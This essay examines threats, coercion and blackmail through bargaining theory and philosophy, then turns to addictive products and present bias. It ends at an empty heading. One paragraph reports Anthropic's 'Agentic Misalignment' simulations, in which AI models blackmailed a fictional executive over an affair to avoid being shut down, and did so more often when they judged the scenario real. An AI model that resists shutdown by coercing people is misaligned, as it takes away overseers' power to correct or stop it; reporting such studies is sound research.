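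Bargaining theory can show what a threat is worth without deciding whether it's wrong. Suppose Ada and Ben can earn 100 by working together and nothing otherwise. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Ada then becomes able to destroy 40 of Ben's goods, at a cost of 10 to herself. If talks fail and she does it, she ends up with −10 and Ben with −40. If Ada's share of the 100 is x, Nash's solution now maximises

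(x + 10) × (140 − x)

The maximum is at x = 65, so Ada gets 65 and Ben gets 35. Each is 75 better off than if Ada had carried out the threat. The threat gains her 15, which is half the difference between the harm to Ben and the cost to her. If destroying the goods also cost her 40, the threat would gain her nothing.

| Situation | If talks fail (Ada, Ben) | Ada's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
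| No threats | 0, 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada can destroy 40 of Ben's goods at a cost of 10 | −10, −40 | 65 | 35 |
| The same, but Ben has hidden half of those goods | −10, −20 | 55 | 45 |
| Each can destroy 40 of the other's goods at a cost of 10 | −50, −50 | 50 | 50 |

The threat produces nothing. It only moves 15 from Ben to Ada, and it gives both of them reasons to waste money. Ada would pay up to 15 for the power to destroy Ben's goods, and Ben would pay up to 10 to hide half of them. If each spends 10 on weapons, they return to an even split of the 100, but each is 10 poorer. If talks then break down, they can lose much more. So even someone with no theory of rights has a reason to want a rule against such threats, and people who didn't know whether they would be Ada or Ben would have a reason to agree to one.

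But Nash's solution doesn't distinguish a threat from bad luck. Suppose Ada makes no threat, but a storm will destroy 40 of Ben's goods unless he makes a deal with her. She gets 70 and Ben gets 30, which is even worse for him than the threat, because Ada loses nothing if the storm hits. Anyone who thinks Ada wrongs Ben in one case and not in the other has to base the difference on how he came to be in danger.

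### Why people believe threats

Nash extended his solution to threats in 1953, but he assumed that both sides were bound to carry them out. Without that assumption, Ben can insist on 50. Ada can then accept and get 50, or destroy his goods and lose 10. Carrying out the threat would leave her 60 worse off than accepting, so Ben can ignore it.

Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that this problem affects most threats. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the punishment usually brings the threatener more trouble and risk and no benefit. A rational victim who knows this will refuse, so making the threat should be pointless, yet threats plainly work.

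One reason is that power is usually unequal. If the threatener can do terrible harm while losing little, the victim would be unwise to rely on the threatener's self-restraint. Reputation matters too. Suppose Ada expects to make ten more deals, and people who believe her threats will give up an extra 15 each time. Losing 60 now could earn her 150 later. She could also commit herself in advance, for example by ordering an employee to burn Ben's goods at noon unless Ben signs, then making sure nobody can reach her to change the order.

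Threateners can also bluff by imitating people who do carry out their threats. Anderson compares this to overusing a shared resource. Each bluffer relies on the credibility of people with real power, and if there are too many bluffers, victims stop believing anyone's threats.

Ben can also build a reputation, by never giving in. Suppose he will deal with ten people, each of whom could make the same threat as Ada. Giving in every time costs him 150. If one person has to carry out the threat before the others believe that he won't give in, Ben loses that person's deal and 40 of his goods, or 90 in total. If it takes two, he loses 180 and would have done better by giving in every time. Refusing therefore leaves Ben better off only if threateners learn quickly. It works best if other potential victims refuse too, because someone who refuses alone may just get hurt. Anderson notes that mass nonviolent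 movements, such as those led by Gandhi and Martin Luther King, have made threats useless in this way, but only after their members had suffered a great deal.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, can recommend refusing a threat even in a single encounter. An agent following it asks which way of making decisions would lead to the best results, including through its effect on anyone who can predict those decisions. If Ada threatens only people she expects to pay, someone who reliably refuses never receives a threat. This depends heavily on Ada's predictions. If she guesses wrong, or has already committed herself to threatening everyone, Ben loses his goods by refusing. Always punishing refusal and always refusing can each sound like a sensible policy, but if one person adopts the first and the other adopts the second, they can destroy everything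 they were bargaining over.

### Telling extortion from hard bargaining

A person who wants to refuse threats has to distinguish them from offers, because someone who rejected every proposal of the form "pay me or else" would never buy anything. A natural approach for decision theorists is to ask what the proposer would do if he knew the other person would never pay. A robber would probably leave, so his demand is extortion, and the victim does better by being someone who never pays. A baker would keep the bread and the customer would go hungry, so the baker's proposal is an offer to trade.

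Nozick separates threats from warnings in a similar way. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 handout for an ethics course, gives the example of an employer who tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather keep the factory open even if the union wins, and mentions closing it only to influence the vote, this is a threat. If the employer would in fact close it after a union win and is simply informing the workers, it's a warning.

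The test is appealing because it doesn't mention rights, but it gets some cases wrong. The slave owner would beat the slave anyway, so the proposal to skip a beating passes as a fair trade. The test also makes ordinary haggling look like extortion. William would sell the sculpture for $1,001 if he knew that Samantha would never pay more, so when he holds out for $1,100, he is refusing a deal he would otherwise accept, purely to influence her.

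One might compare the proposal with a world in which the two people never met. Samantha is better off than if she had never met William, even at $1,100, while the slave would be better off without the owner. But the drowning man is also better off than if nobody had come along, so by this comparison any price for rescuing him counts as trade, even if the rescuer has a duty to help or would have done it for nothing. The comparison is unclear for the corrupt pharmacist's patient, because without that pharmacist there might be an honest one or no pharmacy at all. It seems hard to choose between these without saying what the patient was entitled to.

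### Hale on property as coercion

If the distinction between market pressure and threats keeps depending on rights, perhaps the two don't differ at all. Hale argued this in reply to an economist who thought a free market protected people from coercion by one another. A person with no property has to eat. The law doesn't forbid eating in general, but it forbids eating any particular loaf without its owner's permission. It also forbids growing food on someone else's land or using someone else's machines to make things to sell. Property law therefore leaves the worker to choose between obeying some employer and starving.

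Hale thought that workers coerce employers too. An employer pays more than the bare minimum because workers could otherwise leave, so the employer, like the workers, is acting to avoid something worse. On this view, a person's income is the price that others pay them not to use their "coercive weapons", such as withholding labour or locking up land. Moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would change who does the coercing without reducing the coercion.

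Zwolinski objects in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that the same argument applies to people's bodies. The law stops people from using someone else's kidney without permission, just as it stops them from using someone else's factory. If excluding people from a factory is coercion, so is refusing to donate a kidney to a patient who needs one. Zwolinski adds that if coercion is everywhere, we can't use it to tell which arrangements deserve criticism.

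The result about kidneys is a bigger problem for some of Hale's admirers than for Hale. He insisted that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it, so he could accept the result and say that some coercion is fine. He could also keep his main point, that people can't defend property merely by saying that it leaves everyone free. But his argument doesn't show that markets are bad, so people who quote him against capitalism need another reason.

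### Having no acceptable alternative

G. A. Cohen thought people are forced to do something when they have no reasonable alternative, whether or not anyone has violated their rights. He pointed out that if force required a violation of rights, a justly imprisoned person wouldn't be forced to stay in prison, which is absurd.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti developed a similar view of voluntary choice. In one of her cases, a woman may leave her city at any time, but it stands in the middle of a desert and she would die on the way out, so she stays. Olsaretti thinks this woman is free to leave but doesn't stay voluntarily. In another case, an electric fence surrounds a city, but a woman who loves living there has no wish to go. Olsaretti thinks she stays voluntarily, even though she isn't free to leave. On this view, a choice isn't voluntary if a person makes it because every alternative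 is unacceptable, judged by objective standards such as basic needs. So a worker who takes a terrible job to avoid starving doesn't choose it voluntarily, even if nobody has threatened her and she can choose among ten such employers.

This describes the worker's situation better than Nozick's claim that the choice is voluntary, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about the agreement. The patient who pays the private pharmacist a fair price also has no acceptable alternative. If that made the sale invalid, nobody could safely sell medicine to sick people. A lack of alternatives may give the patient a claim to public help, but it doesn't by itself show that the pharmacist did anything wrong.

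### Zwolinski's graded account

Zwolinski wants to keep Hale's insight but still distinguish a company town from an ordinary job. He proposes defining coercion without moral terms, as a restriction that some people place on other people's options using power backed by institutions such as the law. How much the restriction matters is a separate question of degree. It is more serious when the lost options are important, when few alternatives remain, and when one person directly controls another.

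A town with one employer, starvation wages and no other work does badly on all three counts. A worker with many possible employers and unemployment insurance also faces coercion, in the sense that other people own the factories, but that coercion shouldn't worry anyone much. Zwolinski thinks this view defends markets better than the claim that every voluntary exchange is free of coercion, because it explains why competition is better than monopoly.

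A reader of Zwolinski's summary replied that a bandit can coerce a traveller without any institution behind him. This seems to be a problem with the definition, not with the idea of grading coercion, and Zwolinski could fix it by including private force. Some libertarians have a deeper objection to degrees of coercion. An article in Mises Daily criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for treating both nagging and physical violence as coercion, since a nagged spouse is free to leave. Zwolinski can reply that his scale puts violence far above nagging, but these libertarians think the two differ in kind, so that no amount of nagging could be equivalent to violence.

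The two pharmacists are harder for Zwolinski to deal with. The patient needs the same medicine from each, has the same alternatives and is equally under the pharmacist's control. Zwolinski's three measures therefore give both cases the same grade, although only one pharmacist owes the patient $50. The scale could help a government decide which workers or patients most need better options, but a patient who wants the money back still has to show a right to free medicine.

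## Blackmail and the sale of silence

Suppose Clara sees Martin, a married colleague, kissing someone else in a restaurant. She is free to tell Martin's wife or keep quiet, and she is free to ask Martin for money. But if she tells Martin she will keep quiet for $5,000 and tell his wife otherwise, she is blackmailing him. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, and in most countries it is a crime.

Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, describe blackmail as a combination of two things that are each legal but together are a crime. This "paradox of blackmail" is awkward for anyone who explains bad deals by pointing to threats, because Clara, unlike a robber, threatens only to do something she has a right to do. If Martin pays, both of them prefer the deal to the alternative she described.

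Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction. As Hardin notes in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), people may own a gun and fire it, but they may not kill somebody with it. Still, many people find it natural to think that "if you may do it for free, you may do it for money", a principle that Econlib attributes to the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski. Since Clara may keep the secret for free, the principle would let her charge for it. But it has exceptions, such as a judge, who may rule for the defendant but may not take a fee for doing so.

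So what goes wrong when Clara puts a price on her silence? Three similar deals help to test the answers:

- A thug offers not to burn down Martin's house if Martin pays $5,000.
- Martin's employer pays a departing engineer $5,000 to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal the company's plans.
- Martin notices Clara in the restaurant and offers her $5,000 before she has said a word.

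The thug's deal needs no special theory, because burning down someone's house is wrong anyway. The word "blackmail" first meant something close to this. Hardin explains that English people near the Scottish border paid it to Scottish chieftains, often in cattle or labour, so the chieftains wouldn't raid them. The engineer's contract is routine. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Checkmate On Blackmail* that the law usually lets Clara accept Martin's offer, as long as she doesn't make the first offer. Hanson thinks this is the strangest part of the law, since it rarely matters who proposes a legal deal.

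### Nozick on unproductive exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a blackmailer sells nothing of value. If Clara had never existed, Martin would have lost nothing and would still have his $5,000.

That test alone would also rule out some reasonable deals. Suppose a man plans to put up a hideous building on his own land. The woman next door would be better off without him, but if he really wants the building, Nozick thinks she gets something real when she pays him to give it up. If he invented the plan only to make her pay, she gets only relief from a danger he created for that purpose. Nozick calls a deal unproductive when the buyer would be no worse off without the seller and the seller would have no reason to do what they threaten if they couldn't charge for not doing it. If everyone knew that nobody could sell silence, Clara would have no reason to tell Martin's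 wife, and Martin would be safe.

Nozick says a seller of silence may charge only for what silence costs them. Suppose a writer has found out something embarrassing about a politician. Leaving it out of a book would cost the writer 500 in royalties, and the politician would pay up to 4,000 to keep it secret. They could bargain to any price between 500 and 4,000, and an equal split of the gains would give a price of 2,250. Under Nozick's limit, the writer may charge only 500, so the politician gets the whole gain of 3,500.

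| Who knows the secret | What silence costs them | Most they may charge |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, who has no other reason to tell | Nothing | Nothing |
| The writer | 500 in royalties | 500 |
| A photographer with a newspaper's offer of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Nozick lets the two parties set the price in ordinary trades. For the sale of silence, though, his rule is almost the same as that of Aquinas, who let sellers charge for their own loss but not for the buyer's need.

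Nozick's rule works well in the engineer's case, because the company couldn't safely have shared its plans without some promise of secrecy. Under the same rule, Clara shouldn't take the $5,000, even though Martin offered it unprompted, because she gives up nothing by staying silent. That seems right as a judgement of Clara, but it gives no reason for the law to treat asking for money differently from accepting it.

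A bigger problem is that the rule favours spiteful people. In a footnote, Nozick says a writer who delights in revealing secrets "may charge differently", presumably because such a writer gives up some fun by staying silent. So someone who would love to ruin Martin may charge him for silence, while Clara, who doesn't care either way, may not.

Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, argues that if Clara is bluffing, the deal is unproductive, because a ban on blackmail would leave Martin no worse off. But if she means to tell his wife unless he pays, a ban might lead her to tell straight away, and Martin would lose the chance to stop her. Wysocki concludes that sincere blackmail can be productive. He also thinks that productivity doesn't matter morally, and that a libertarian law should forbid only the bluff, as a kind of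 fraud.

This argument assumes that if Clara would tell when Martin refuses to pay, she would also tell if she couldn't ask him for money. But she might carry out her threat only so that the next person believes her. If nobody could sell silence, she would have no such reputation to protect and so no reason to tell. Wysocki's point does apply to people who would enjoy telling. His own proposal also has an odd result, since a blackmailer who would never have told anyone commits a crime, while one who would have carried out the threat may keep the money.

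### Bargaining with someone else's leverage

The legal scholar James Lindgren suggested in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else. Martin fears what his wife will do, so the grievance is hers. Clara uses that grievance to get money for herself, while the wife gets nothing and still doesn't know the secret.

This explains some differences that Nozick's account misses. If Martin's wife learns of the affair and uses it to get a better divorce settlement, she is using her own grievance. A prosecutor may also offer a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea, because the prosecutor is supposed to use the public's power for the public's benefit. If the prosecutor dropped the charge for $5,000 in cash, the deal would look much more like Clara's.

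The engineer's contract is also acceptable on Lindgren's account, since the plans concern only the company and its rivals. But if the engineer were paid to hide that the company's cars have faulty brakes, the leverage would come from drivers who might be hurt, and the contract would be wrong even though the company offered it. On the same account, Clara is also wrong to accept Martin's offer, because his wife's grievance is still what makes Clara's silence valuable.

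Hardin objects that Lindgren assumes the leverage belongs to someone else. Clara obtained the information honestly, and she may give or sell it to a newspaper. Dealers constantly profit from knowing something about two people that neither knows about the other, and nobody says that they are using their customers' leverage. We can't say whose secret it is without a theory of who has a right to know what.

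The account has even more trouble with secrets that are nobody else's business. Hardin suggests that the typical real case of blackmail may be a threat to reveal that someone is gay. If the victim's employer would fire him for being gay, the threat works because of the employer's prejudice. The employer has no right to know, so the blackmailer isn't taking leverage that rightly belongs to the employer or anyone else. Yet this is surely one of the worst kinds of blackmail. Blackmail can therefore be terrible without the extra wrong Lindgren has identified in cases like Martin's, where the silence also cheats somebody with a real claim to the truth.

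### The cost of digging up secrets

Economists have also objected that blackmail wastes effort, an argument made by Ronald Coase and later by the judge Douglas Ginsburg and the lawyer Paul Shechtman. Maggiolino, Montani and Tuzet (2014), in *The Market for Gossip*, describe blackmail as digging up dirt that would otherwise remain buried and then reburying it for pay.

Suppose a detective spends $2,000 following Martin, discovers the affair and charges him $5,000 to keep quiet. Only Martin and his lover knew about the affair before the search, and the public still doesn't know after the payment. The $5,000 has moved from Martin to the detective, and the $2,000 worth of work has produced nothing.

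If blackmail were easy and legal, more people would try it. Suppose a search costs $500 and one search in ten finds a secret that someone will pay $5,000 to hide. Ten searches then cost as much as the one victim pays, so blackmailers as a group earn nothing and the whole $5,000 has gone on searching. People with secrets would also spend money on hiding them. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, adds that a ban lets people do embarrassing but legal things without worrying that they will have to pay to keep them private.

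This is probably the best answer to Hanson's puzzle about first offers. A detective can't make a living by waiting for strangers to guess what he knows and offer him money, so banning requests for payment removes most of the reason to look for secrets. Someone who already has a secret can still accept an offer. The engineer's contract doesn't lead anyone to look for secrets.

But Clara came across the secret by chance while having dinner. If wasted effort were the only problem with blackmail, she would have done nothing wrong, yet few people would think much better of her than of the detective. A law against blackmail could still cover her, because courts can't easily tell who stumbled on a secret and who went looking for it. That justifies the law but doesn't explain how Clara wronged Martin.

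Blackmail can also prevent waste. Mises Wire gives the example of an embarrassing photograph of a famous musician, who would pay $12,000 to keep it private. Suppose a tabloid would pay $10,000. The photo is then worth more to the musician, and selling it to him protects his privacy. If the law bans the photographer from approaching him, the photo will probably go to the tabloid. For a similar reason, Maggiolino and colleagues warn in their paper's subtitle that punishing paparazzi produces inefficiency.

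Whether the photographer has already taken the picture matters a lot. Once it exists, selling it to the musician rather than the tabloid may be best for everyone except the tabloid's readers. But if photographers know they can sell such pictures to musicians, they will spend more nights outside musicians' houses to get them.

### Motive and the intention to harm

Perhaps the mistake is to assume that Clara is morally free to tell Martin's wife. The law lets her, but people's motives for telling the truth rarely matter legally. Levy (2007) argues in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* that disclosure stays legal because society values free speech more than protection from emotional injury. A law can allow cruel disclosures in order to protect those made in good faith, without implying that cruelty is acceptable.

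Morally, Clara's reasons matter more. A friend who believes that Martin's wife deserves to know may tell her and accept that Martin will suffer, whereas Clara would tell her to make him suffer for refusing to pay. Clara can't easily claim to be acting for the wife's sake, because she offered to hide the truth for $5,000.

Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, traces the hardest blackmail cases to the intuition behind the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that causing harm on purpose can be wrong even where causing the same harm as a side effect would be permissible. On this intuition, a person can be to blame for aiming at a harm even if they reasonably believe it is the lesser evil. Westen thinks lawmakers misapply the idea when they use it to criminalize such blackmail, though he accepts that motives matter in other parts of criminal law.

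*Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) puts more weight on the threat. It argues that threats are wrong unless something justifies them, and that they can invalidate the victim's consent even if the threatened act is legal. This fits the test cases well, because Clara and the thug both make threats, while the engineer doesn't, and neither does Clara if Martin makes the first offer.

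However, people often demand money by threatening to do something legal that will hurt. Workers threaten to strike, and customers threaten to leave bad reviews. A builder might say to a client, "Pay the bill you owe me or I'll tell your neighbours that you don't pay." The builder wants the threat to hurt, yet this seems far less bad than what Clara does. The natural explanation is that the client owes the money and the secret is about the debt, whereas Martin owes Clara nothing. So a theory based on threats and motives must also consider what the blackmailer is entitled to demand, as Lindgren's does.

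### Repeated demands

If Martin pays, Clara still knows his secret. She can come back next month for another $5,000, and she can now also threaten to reveal that he paid her. The legal scholar George Fletcher thought blackmail is wrong because this continuing power lets the blackmailer dominate the victim, who can never be sure that the demands are over.

A blackmailer's threat is also unusually believable. Destroying Ben's goods would have cost Ada 10, but Clara can carry out her threat with a two-line email. As Hardin notes, she may gain nothing by sending it after Martin refuses, but she would also lose almost nothing.

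Hardin points out that repeated demands are partly caused by the law. Courts don't enforce blackmail contracts, so the victim has no protection against being cheated. The photographer could take $12,000 from the musician and then sell the picture to the tabloid for another $10,000. If blackmail were legal, the contract could include a penalty of more than $22,000 for publishing, and the photographer would lose money by cheating. The engineer's contract works this way, which is one reason the company doesn't live in fear of the engineer.

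A contract with Clara wouldn't bind the waiter who also saw Martin, though. The waiter could demand another $5,000 even after Martin had paid Clara. Hardin thinks this instability might be a good enough reason to ban blackmail even if it isn't morally wrong.

Domination explains why blackmail is so frightening, but blackmail would still be somewhat wrong without it. Suppose Clara is moving abroad, nobody else knows the secret, and she signs a watertight contract and demands $5,000 only once. Her demand would still be nasty.

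### The case for legal blackmail

Libertarians who defend blackmail mostly argue that it should be legal, without claiming that it is nice. Rothbard, whom Nozick quotes, described it as payment for the service of not publicising information, and argued that a free society wouldn't forbid it because it involves no violence. On this view, Martin has no right to Clara's silence, so she takes nothing that belongs to him when she offers to sell it. The economist Walter Block has defended this view for decades. It is consistent, and because it concerns what the law may punish, a person can accept it and still despise Clara.

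Hanson makes the bolder argument that blackmail may do some good. People have always used gossip to enforce social norms, since someone who might cheat, bully or steal has to worry that others will find out and tell. Most people accept that gossip does more good than harm, even though some of it is cruel. Legal blackmail would slightly strengthen people's incentives to look for others' secrets and to avoid having their own. So Hanson asks why people should accept gossip but reject slightly stronger incentives of the same kind.

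He also thinks ordinary people would hardly notice the change. Rich and famous people have the most to lose from exposure, and he suspects that their dislike of blackmail is the main practical reason it remains illegal.

Hanson ran Twitter polls to show that most opposition to blackmail doesn't rest on its consequences. Respondents opposed blackmail by 3 to 1, but they supported it by 12 to 1 when the blackmailer wanted the other person to keep a secret in return. They supported it by 3 to 2 as a way to get fair treatment, and split evenly when the blackmailer wanted help with child care in a medical crisis. Hanson argues that the harm of blackmail should depend mainly on the secret, not on what the blackmailer wants in return.

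The polls are better evidence against purely economic theories than against the ban. Someone who demands fair treatment resembles the builder who demands payment of a debt, and a swap of secrets leaves neither person in the other's power, so respondents may have been reacting to real moral differences. Hanson's figures also come from an informal poll of Twitter users, which makes them weak evidence of what the public thinks.

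### The debate between Hanson and Mowshowitz

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the other side in a 2020 LessWrong debate. In the transcript, *Should Blackmail be Legal?*, he accepts that gossip is good on the whole, since people usually share it because a listener will find it useful or interesting. But he argues that a blackmailer looks for whatever will hurt the victim most, because the price depends on the hurt. Oliver Habryka, another participant, said that if spreading some piece of information would do someone $10,000 of damage, a blackmailer can get roughly $10,000 for it, whether or not the public would gain from knowing.

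Hanson replied that divorce lawyers, political campaigns and muckraking journalists already look for whatever is most damaging, and few people want to ban them. If some kinds of information are purely harmful, such as passwords or nude photographs, the law can forbid people to reveal them at all. That would be simpler than allowing people to reveal a secret but not to ask for money to stay silent.

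Mowshowitz answered that nobody could write a complete list. Sharing someone's home address may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the conversation. A commenter on Pace's *Highlights from the Blackmail Debate* (2020) gave other examples, including a traumatic childhood, a crush on a friend and plans for a surprise party. Making it a crime to mention a surprise party would be absurd, but letting people earn money by threatening to spoil one would also be bad. A ban on blackmail discourages such threats without making the disclosure itself a crime.

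This reply weakens Hanson's claim that a ban on asking for money is pointlessly complicated, because sometimes the simplest way to reduce a harmful activity is to stop people from profiting from it.

They also disagreed about how well the present law deters blackmail. Hanson said that a clever blackmailer can tell the victim, "I know this thing about you," offer sympathy and walk away, leaving the victim to propose a payment. He probably exaggerated how safe this is, since a court can treat a clear enough hint as a demand. Mowshowitz thought that having to hint, hire lawyers and risk prison deters many people, and that blackmail would increase enormously if anyone could open an office and do it.

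Mowshowitz also worried that people might create secrets to sell. Someone could lure Martin into an affair, film it and demand money to keep quiet. Hanson answered that political opponents and reporters already have reasons to create such secrets. They do, but only when an audience would care. Many more people would be worth trapping for a blackmailer, who only needs the victim to be afraid.

Mowshowitz thought the most dangerous blackmailers want corrupt favors rather than money. Most people have little cash to take, but a judge, a senator or a journalist can do things for a blackmailer that no honest person would pay them to do. Hanson thought that fear of blackmail makes politicians behave better, but Mowshowitz thought it makes them obey the blackmailer, which matters much more than their sexual conduct.

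In simulations reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company, where each model could read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. These are all 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

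About 70 people watched the debate between Hanson and Mowshowitz, and by the end Mowshowitz had lost half of his support among them. Ben Pace, who moderated, went from thinking blackmail should be illegal to being confused. Hanson closed by arguing that nobody had produced evidence that legal blackmail would do more harm than gossip does. That is true, but he had no evidence that it would do less. Evidence either way is hard to get because everyone involved in successful blackmail has a reason to keep quiet.

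### Whether blackmail deters wrongdoing

Hanson's best example of deterrence is a powerful man who has affairs with his employees. Hanson mentions the television host David Letterman, who went public about relationships with members of his staff after someone tried to blackmail him. Hanson argues that if people like Letterman expected to pay for secrecy, they would have fewer of these affairs and there would be less sexual harassment.

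Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from the case. People often forgive someone who confesses rather than give in to blackmail, because the blackmailer looks worse. If blackmail were respectable, a victim could no longer count on that sympathy and would find it harder to refuse.

The price of silence is also a poor measure of how much someone deserves to pay. It depends on how much exposure would hurt the victim, as Hanson says, and on how much money the victim has, as Pace pointed out. A gay man with a prejudiced employer might pay $20,000 to keep his job, while a manager who bullies his staff might pay nothing if his bosses already know and don't care. Blackmail would then deter the first man's harmless relationships but not the manager's bullying. One of Hanson's readers noticed another problem, according to Econlib. If blackmail is good because it enforces social norms, the norm against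 blackmail should count too.

Even when a secret concerns serious wrongdoing, a blackmailer has little reason to want the wrongdoing to stop. Suppose a manager harasses his employees and pays a witness $1,000 a month to keep quiet. The payments may discourage him a little. But the witness now loses $1,000 a month if the truth comes out, and the next employee takes the job without warning. Mowshowitz argued that legal blackmail would lead to fewer revelations, because many people who now expose wrongdoing would sell their silence instead.

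He compared this with rewards for reporting crimes. If the police pay for information, society can offer the most for the crimes it most wants to stop, and the public finds out what happened. Hanson replied that society could have both and let each witness choose. But the two would compete. If the police offered $1,000 for information about a theft and the thief $5,000 for silence, a witness who wanted the money would go to the thief.

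## Addictive products and other uses of a buyer's wants against the buyer

Just as a blackmailer profits from a victim's fears, a seller can profit from a buyer's wants and leave the buyer worse off, without threatening anyone. The consent rule gives no grounds for objecting to this, because it takes people's wants as given.

The argument from gain also assumes that buyers' wants are fairly stable and that satisfying them leaves buyers better off. These assumptions can fail when a product creates a habit, when people want one thing in advance and another at the moment of purchase, when their preferences are circular, or when the seller produced the want.

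### Rational addiction

Habits may not be a problem at all. Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even people with strong addictions usually plan ahead and do what they expect to be best for them over time.

In their model, past use builds up a stock, which fades if the person stops. With a harmful product, a larger stock makes each dose less satisfying (tolerance) but increases the difference in satisfaction between having another dose and going without. A person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later.

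Suppose a smoker's stock of past smoking each year is half the sum of last year's stock and last year's daily cigarettes. Taking all future effects into account, the smoker's best plan is to smoke 10 fewer cigarettes a day than twice the stock, or none if twice the stock is less than 10. With a stock of exactly 10, they smoke 10 a day forever. With a stock of 12, they smoke 14 a day the first year, then 16, then 19. With a stock of 8, they smoke 6 a day, then 4, then 1, then none. Becker and Murphy think tipping points like this explain why few people keep smoking just a little, and how a temporary shock, such as a divorce or peer pressure at school, can leave someone permanently addicted.

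In this model, the seller does nothing wrong, because a rational smoker considers future harm before buying. If a pack costs $5 and the smoker expects it to do $15 worth of harm later, they buy it only if smoking it is worth at least $20 to them. A cheap first pack doesn't trap the buyer either, because a buyer who expects the price to rise will smoke less now. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

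Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the product. Even if this is true, it may do little to justify selling it to them. Going without hurts a smoker partly because of the packs the seller has already sold them. The next pack can therefore be better than no pack, even if the smoker would have been better off never starting. In Becker and Murphy's model, the smoker accepted this risk at the start, so the defence of the seller depends on how well people foresee their own use.

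Young smokers are bad at predicting whether they will quit. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), cite a survey in which 56 percent of American high school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of those who expected to continue.

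### Present bias and the case for a tax

Foresight may not be enough anyway. Suppose a product gives a buyer 6 units of pleasure today and costs 10 tomorrow, and the buyer counts everything after today at half its value:

| When the buyer decides | Value of the pleasure | Value of the cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| On the day | 6 | −5 | 1 |

The buyer would have refused the day before but accepts on the day. Economists call this present bias. In the standard formula, which Gruber and Köszegi take from the economist David Laibson, a person maximises

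U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + δ³U₃ + …)

U₀ is how well things go now, and U₁, U₂ and so on are how well they go in later periods. Ordinary impatience makes δ less than 1, and present bias makes β less than 1. The buyer in the table has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. If β were 1, as it is in Becker and Murphy's model, the buyer would make the same choice on both days.

A seller can charge this buyer up to 1 on the day. At that price, the buyer loses 5 overall and the seller gains at most 1, so a trade they both wanted destroys 4. If the buyer can pay tomorrow, the seller can charge up to 2, because the buyer counts the payment at half its value too. The day before, the buyer would have paid up to 2 for a lock that made the purchase impossible. The same shop could sell the buyer the lock and then, a day later, the key. Gruber and Köszegi expect markets to undercut self-control in roughly this way. If one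 company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug to relieve the pain.

Gruber and Köszegi use the term "internality" for harm that people do to their later selves and ignore when they choose. They argue that governments should tax internalities as they tax harm to other people. Even a tempted buyer might agree. Suppose the buyer faces the same temptation today and tomorrow, and a tax of 2 stops them from giving in on both days. From today's point of view, the buyer loses 1 by going without today but gains 2 by going without tomorrow. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, a small tax on smoking makes a smoker better off as judged at every point in the smoker's life.

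Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, about 100 times as much as common estimates of its cost to other people. They assume a modest present bias, with a monthly β of 0.9, which means that smokers give future harm a tenth less weight than they should, or about $3 a pack. The best tax is somewhat lower than that because smokers who know about their problem already hold back a little. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that the tax should be at least $1 a pack higher than harm to others would justify.

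Gruber and Köszegi have weaker evidence that smokers are present-biased than that they think ahead. They used records of how much new mothers smoked and found that smoking fell after states had passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. That rules out smokers who ignore the future, but it fits both rational and present-biased smokers, and they couldn't tell from their data which model was right. Failed attempts to quit suggest present bias more strongly. By 1993, 38 million of America's 46 million smokers had tried to quit, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. A rational smoker might also try and fail while learning how hard it is to quit, but Gruber and Köszegi doubt that anyone learns so slowly.

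### Cues that trigger mistakes

In all these models, a smoker who lights up prefers to do so at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that addicts often use a drug by mistake, even judged by their preferences at that moment. Past use makes them sensitive to cues such as a familiar bar or the smell of smoke. A cue can put them into a "hot" mode in which they use the drug regardless of their preferences. They may want it intensely without liking it much. Addicts know this and try to manage it, for example by avoiding the bar. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, add that drug use is sometimes such a mistake and sometimes rational.

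If they are right, a tax can't prevent a purchase that someone makes in the hot mode and only makes the mistake more expensive. Where sellers put their cues also matters. A tobacco company that advertises to the general public may persuade some people that they would enjoy smoking, but if it pays for its logo to appear outside a quit-smoking clinic, it is looking for buyers who have already decided against the product.

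### The digital addiction experiment

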